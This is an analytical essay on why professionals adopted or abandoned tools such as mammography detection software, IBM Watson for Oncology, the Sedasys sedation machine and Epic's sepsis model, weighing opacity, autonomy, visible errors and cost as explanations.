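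This case supports both the opacity claim and the idea that people want to feel in control, which are hard to separate here. An operator who can't see the pulp can't check the figures on her screen or see that her actions have changed anything. But an explanation of the controller's reasoning would not have shown her the pulp. According to Management Today's *I wouldn't bank on IT* (1988), a review of the book, operators had to rely on closed-circuit television pictures of the floors they used to walk.

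The mistrust faded in some places. At one mill, operators later used the system to turn their old guesses about costs into exact figures. Lee and See report that trust in the new technology came first from trial and error, then from understanding how it worked, and finally from faith. Workers who had used computers before also accepted the technology more readily. They may have found the system less opaque because computers were familiar, but they may also have had less manual skill to lose.

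In *Psychological and Organizational Implications of Computer-Mediated Work*, Zuboff (1981) describes a clearer case of professionals refusing a tool. A bank installed software that did routine credit calculations, and six months later none of the department's 20 credit analysts had ever used it. "Why should I let it do my thinking for me?" one asked. Opacity is an unlikely reason for their refusal, because they already did these calculations themselves. They felt that the software was taking over part of their professional judgment, although the bank's technologists thought it would spare them only the most mechanical part of the job.

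Zuboff describes account officers at a bank who resisted a system that showed how profitable each customer was. Better information left them less room for decisions that felt creative, one of the main pleasures of the job. This supports the claim that professionals reject tools that reduce their autonomy, but counts against the claim that they reject tools for being opaque, because the officers disliked how much the system revealed. Zuboff also mentions reasons specific to the period. Some managers and professionals thought typing into a terminal was beneath them, or did not want to lose their secretaries.

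Managers can also withdraw a tool that its users want. Zuboff, in *Short-Circuiting New Technology*, describes a drug company where top management shut down a computer conferencing system because it threatened the chain of command. The system had 2,400 users and, according to Management Today, saved them ten hours of conversation a week. Its reviewer doubts Zuboff's general explanation that managers were protecting their authority, and suspects that the need to make a profit caused many of the problems she saw. Interviews are poor evidence for choosing between these explanations, because a manager with either motive could give the same reason.

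### Mammography software that insurers paid for

The US Food and Drug Administration approved the first software that marks possible cancers on mammograms in 1998. *Artificial Intelligence for the Future Radiology Diagnostic Service* reports that initial adoption was under 5%. Medicare, the US government's insurance programme for older people, then began to pay extra for mammograms read with the software. By 2008, radiologists were using it for 74% of mammograms, according to *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*.

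Early evidence on its accuracy was mixed. Fenton and colleagues (2007) compared breast imaging centres before and after seven of them installed the software. At those seven, the share of healthy women whom radiologists correctly cleared fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, and biopsies rose by about a fifth. The share of cancers found did not clearly improve. A 2011 follow-up also found more recalls of healthy women and no improvement in the share of cancers detected or how early radiologists caught them.

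*Computer-Aided Detection of Breast Cancer* cites a 2008 study by Gromet of 231,221 mammograms, which found that computer-aided detection software helped a radiologist working alone detect more cancers with only a small rise in recalls. But Lehman and colleagues (2015) found no benefit in a study of 271 radiologists and 323,973 women. Radiologists detected 85.3% of cancers with the software and 87.3% without it, and they cleared almost the same share of healthy women either way.

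Radiologists had a more immediate reason to dismiss the marks. In one test, an early version of the software made an average of 1.8 false marks per normal mammogram. If five women in 1,000 have cancer, a radiologist who reads 100 mammograms a day would see about 180 false marks a day but only one cancer every two days. The breast radiologists whom Lebovitz and colleagues watched dismissed the marks at a glance. They were therefore reacting to a long record of visible errors, which they judged fairly accurately.

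Yet few organisations gave up the software. It was just as opaque when its use reached 74% as when its use was 5%, so opacity can't explain the increase. Payment probably does, although other things changed over those years, such as the move from film to digital images, which made the software easier to run. Medicare paid clinics for using the software even if the radiologist ignored every mark it made.

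*Computer-Aided Detection for Breast Cancer Screening in Clinical Settings* reports that Medicare spent $33.7 million on fees for computer-aided detection in 2008. It also reports that in Britain, where two people normally read each mammogram, replacing one of them with the software would have raised costs by £227 to £590 per 1,000 women, depending on the size of the screening unit. American clinics could therefore make money from software that would have lost money for British ones, whatever radiologists thought of it.

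### Watson at MD Anderson and abroad

In 2012, MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas began working with IBM on a version of its Watson software that would read patients' records and suggest treatments. University of Texas auditors reported in 2016 that the project had cost about $62 million and that doctors were not using the system to treat patients.

Most doctors never got the chance to accept or reject Watson, although people often cite it as a case of doctors rejecting AI. The auditors examined contracts and payments, and said that their report was not an opinion on whether the system worked. The hospital had meanwhile moved to new record-keeping software, and nobody had connected Watson to it. The audit therefore supports an explanation based on cost and management, and provides little evidence about opacity, skill loss, professional autonomy or visible errors.

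IBM sold a separate product, Watson for Oncology, to hospitals in several countries. Doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer centre in New York, had helped train it. It sorted treatments into those it recommended, those to consider and those to avoid, and linked to research on them.

Most tests of Watson measured how often it agreed with local doctors. In an Indian study of 638 breast cancer cases, Watson recommended the treatment chosen by the hospital's panel of specialists, or listed it for consideration, in 73% of cases. The figure rose to 93% after the panel reviewed the cases where it had disagreed with Watson. The news site STAT reported in 2017 that a Danish hospital had dropped the product after finding agreement in only about a third of cases.

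Watson could have been right in some of the Danish cases where the doctors disagreed with it, since agreement doesn't measure accuracy. Some disagreement could also reflect differences between countries in their guidelines and in which drugs they pay for. But STAT reported in 2018 on internal IBM documents that described unsafe and incorrect recommendations, and a Florida doctor's complaint that his hospital couldn't use the product for most cases. Poor advice is enough to explain these complaints, without any tendency among doctors to overreact to errors.

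Opacity may have reduced the use of Watson. Its links showed a doctor the research on a treatment, but not why Watson recommended it for her patient. Some of the recommendations reflected the preferences of the New York doctors who had trained it. A Danish doctor who knew this would have had a better reason to reject the advice, so more transparency might have reduced use further. IBM agreed in 2022 to sell much of its health business, a decision that also depended on sales and on the company's other plans.

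### The sedation machine that anaesthetists opposed

Sedasys gave patients propofol, a fast-acting sedative, through a drip during colonoscopies and examinations of the upper gut. It monitored their oxygen, heart rate, breathing and blood pressure. According to an FDA document, it checked that they were still responsive by prompting them with a sound or vibration to squeeze a handheld switch. A doctor or nurse could operate it with no anaesthetist in the room.

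The machine could reduce the dose on its own, but only a clinician could increase it, according to a *Case study* of the product by the US government's National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics. The manufacturer, a division of Johnson & Johnson, had added this limit as a safety measure to win approval.

The Pink Sheet's *J&J Appeals FDA "Not-Approvable" Letter For Sedasys Sedation System* reports that the FDA's outside advisers voted eight to two in favor of approving Sedasys. The agency still rejected the machine in 2010, and the American Society of Anesthesiologists backed the rejection. The FDA then approved Sedasys in 2013 for healthy patients having routine procedures. Johnson & Johnson's *FDA Grants Premarket Approval (PMA) For The SEDASYS® System For Healthy Patients* (2013) said that the machine reduced the risks of oversedation and helped patients recover faster.

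Four hospitals were using the Sedasys anesthesia system by mid-2015, according to Gizmodo Australia. Johnson & Johnson stopped selling it in March 2016, about 17 months after the launch date that NCSES gives. The people who operated it do not seem to have caused its withdrawal. Gapinski reports in *Ethicon Pulling Sedasys Anesthesia System* that users praised it for shortening recovery compared with the usual drugs, midazolam and fentanyl.

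The most vocal opponents were anaesthetists, whose work it would have replaced. They argued that a machine could not match the care and diligence of a trained professional. This fits Abbott's account of professions competing over who may do which work, but the anaesthetists may have been right, and their fees may not have been their only concern. Too much propofol can stop a patient's breathing, so a specialist could sincerely object on safety grounds to a machine that also threatened her income.

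There were several explanations for the withdrawal:

- The company said that it wanted to concentrate on products with better prospects for growth. It had announced a month earlier that it would cut about 3,000 jobs in its medical device business.
- NCSES blames a lack of demand, which it traces to the anaesthetists' opposition and to the limits on what the machine could do.
- A serious recall in May 2015 may also have put buyers off. ICIJ's *Recall of Device Recall SEDASYS* records that disinfecting methods outside the instructions had damaged the plastic of the control unit.

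The company's statement and NCSES's explanation are compatible, because a product that few hospitals buy has poor prospects for growth. It is harder to tell how much the anaesthetists contributed to the weak sales. Engadget's *J&J's anesthesia-bot loses against its human counterparts* (2016) reports that their society campaigned against Sedasys and backed down once its use was limited to routine procedures. If the campaign led to that limit, the profession helped make the machine unprofitable, even though it later dropped its objection. The campaign may have mattered much less if the FDA would have set the same limit anyway.

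The financial case for Sedasys was also weaker than it looked. Engadget reports that it cut the cost of sedation from $2,000 to between $150 and $200 per procedure. That saving depended on replacing an anaesthetist, so it didn't apply in clinics where a nurse gave midazolam and fentanyl under the examining doctor's supervision. Where an insurer paid the anaesthetist's fee, the insurer might have kept the saving while the hospital paid for the machine.

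Sedasys therefore provides the best evidence among these cases for the autonomy claim, but that evidence concerns a profession and its market. It shows little about why an individual stops using a tool. Sales in Canada and Europe, where regulators approved the machine before the FDA did, might help separate the effect of the American campaign from that of the machine's other drawbacks.

### Epic's sepsis model

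Epic, which makes the record-keeping software in many American hospitals, supplied them with a model that estimated each patient's risk of sepsis and could alert staff. Sánchez cites an independent test in which the model had an area under the curve of 0.63. This means that, given a random patient with sepsis and a random patient without it, the model would assign the higher risk score to the patient with sepsis 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

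Wong and colleagues (2021) ran the test on records from Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system. About 7% of patients had sepsis. At the alert threshold the researchers examined, the model flagged 33% of these patients and 17% of the others. Among 1,000 patients, it would therefore flag 23 of the 70 with sepsis, miss 47 and raise about 158 false alarms, so only about one alert in eight would be correct.

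The hospital had stopped using the model's alerts more than a year before this result appeared. Finlayson and colleagues (2021) report that the hospital turned the model off in April 2020 because the pandemic had changed the mix of patients and the model was raising too many false alerts. The recorded reason was visible errors, which can explain the decision without any unfair prejudice against algorithms.

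Other hospitals kept the model. In 2022, STAT reported that Epic had revised it and was advising hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. American hospitals don't have to announce when they turn such a model on or off, so public records don't show how many dropped it, adjusted it or left it running.

Staff would have had trouble judging the model from experience because they could see its false alarms but received no alert for the 47 patients it missed. Sánchez points out that clinicians can recognise an output that contradicts what they see at the bedside, but a decline in a model's performance across all patients can go unnoticed. Epic also treated the model's details as proprietary, which made it harder for outsiders to check. Opacity may therefore have helped to keep a poor tool in use, the opposite of what the opacity claim predicts.

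Clinicians kept using the sepsis system that Henry and colleagues studied, even though they did not fully understand it either. They confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated, about three times the share of correct alerts in the Michigan test. The two studies counted correct alerts differently, and the developers of the system that clinicians kept using had worked closely with staff. Even so, the difference in accuracy more plausibly explains the different outcomes than opacity does, since both systems were opaque.

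### Failures that make the news

These cases are well known partly because they make good stories. Watson had won a quiz show, Sedasys put a machine in competition with doctors, and Epic's model was in use at hundreds of hospitals. NCSES compiled its research on failed products from openly available articles, including some in the *New York Times* and *Fast Company*. Its explanation of Sedasys may therefore overemphasize the public fight with anaesthetists, which journalists would be more likely to cover than a hospital's calculation that the machine would not pay for itself.

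Many tools disappear without publicity. MDLinx's *AI tools that died once they met the reality of clinical workflow* (2026) describes an "invisible graveyard" of medical AI that did well in trials and then failed in practice. It quotes Thomas Kingsley, who directs applied AI at UCLA Health, as saying that an accurate model will "quietly die on the vine" if it adds 30 seconds per patient. That would add 50 minutes a day for a radiologist who reads 100 scans. The article names no withdrawn tool and gives no count, so it is an informed opinion about why tools fail rather than a measurement.

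It also lists automatic chart summaries among the tools that clinicians have adopted fastest. But clinicians in the UCLA trial used a smaller share of their summaries as the trial went on. A tool can spread quickly across hospitals while the people who have it use it less over time, and news outlets may not report either trend.

When a quiet withdrawal becomes known, it is often because staff wrote about it. Two examples published in 2025 are the colonoscopy device at Stanford and the drug alert system at a large medical centre. Staff stopped using both because they did not help enough. Hospitals that publish such findings probably measure performance more carefully than most, so these cases may make withdrawals look more rational than they usually are.

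Uneven reporting alone could create the impression that professionals abandon opaque tools more often than transparent ones. Suppose that hospitals try 200 tools of each kind and drop 40 of each. Journalists cover half of the dropped opaque tools, because a mysterious algorithm is interesting, but only a tenth of the dropped transparent ones. Readers would hear about 20 opaque tools and four transparent ones, so opaque tools would make up 83% of the failures they knew about, even though opacity had made no difference.

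The 160 opaque tools that stayed in use would get little attention. A list of famous failures leaves out the lung nodule detector and the blood clot alarm that radiologists kept using, as well as mammography software, which belonged to this group for years.
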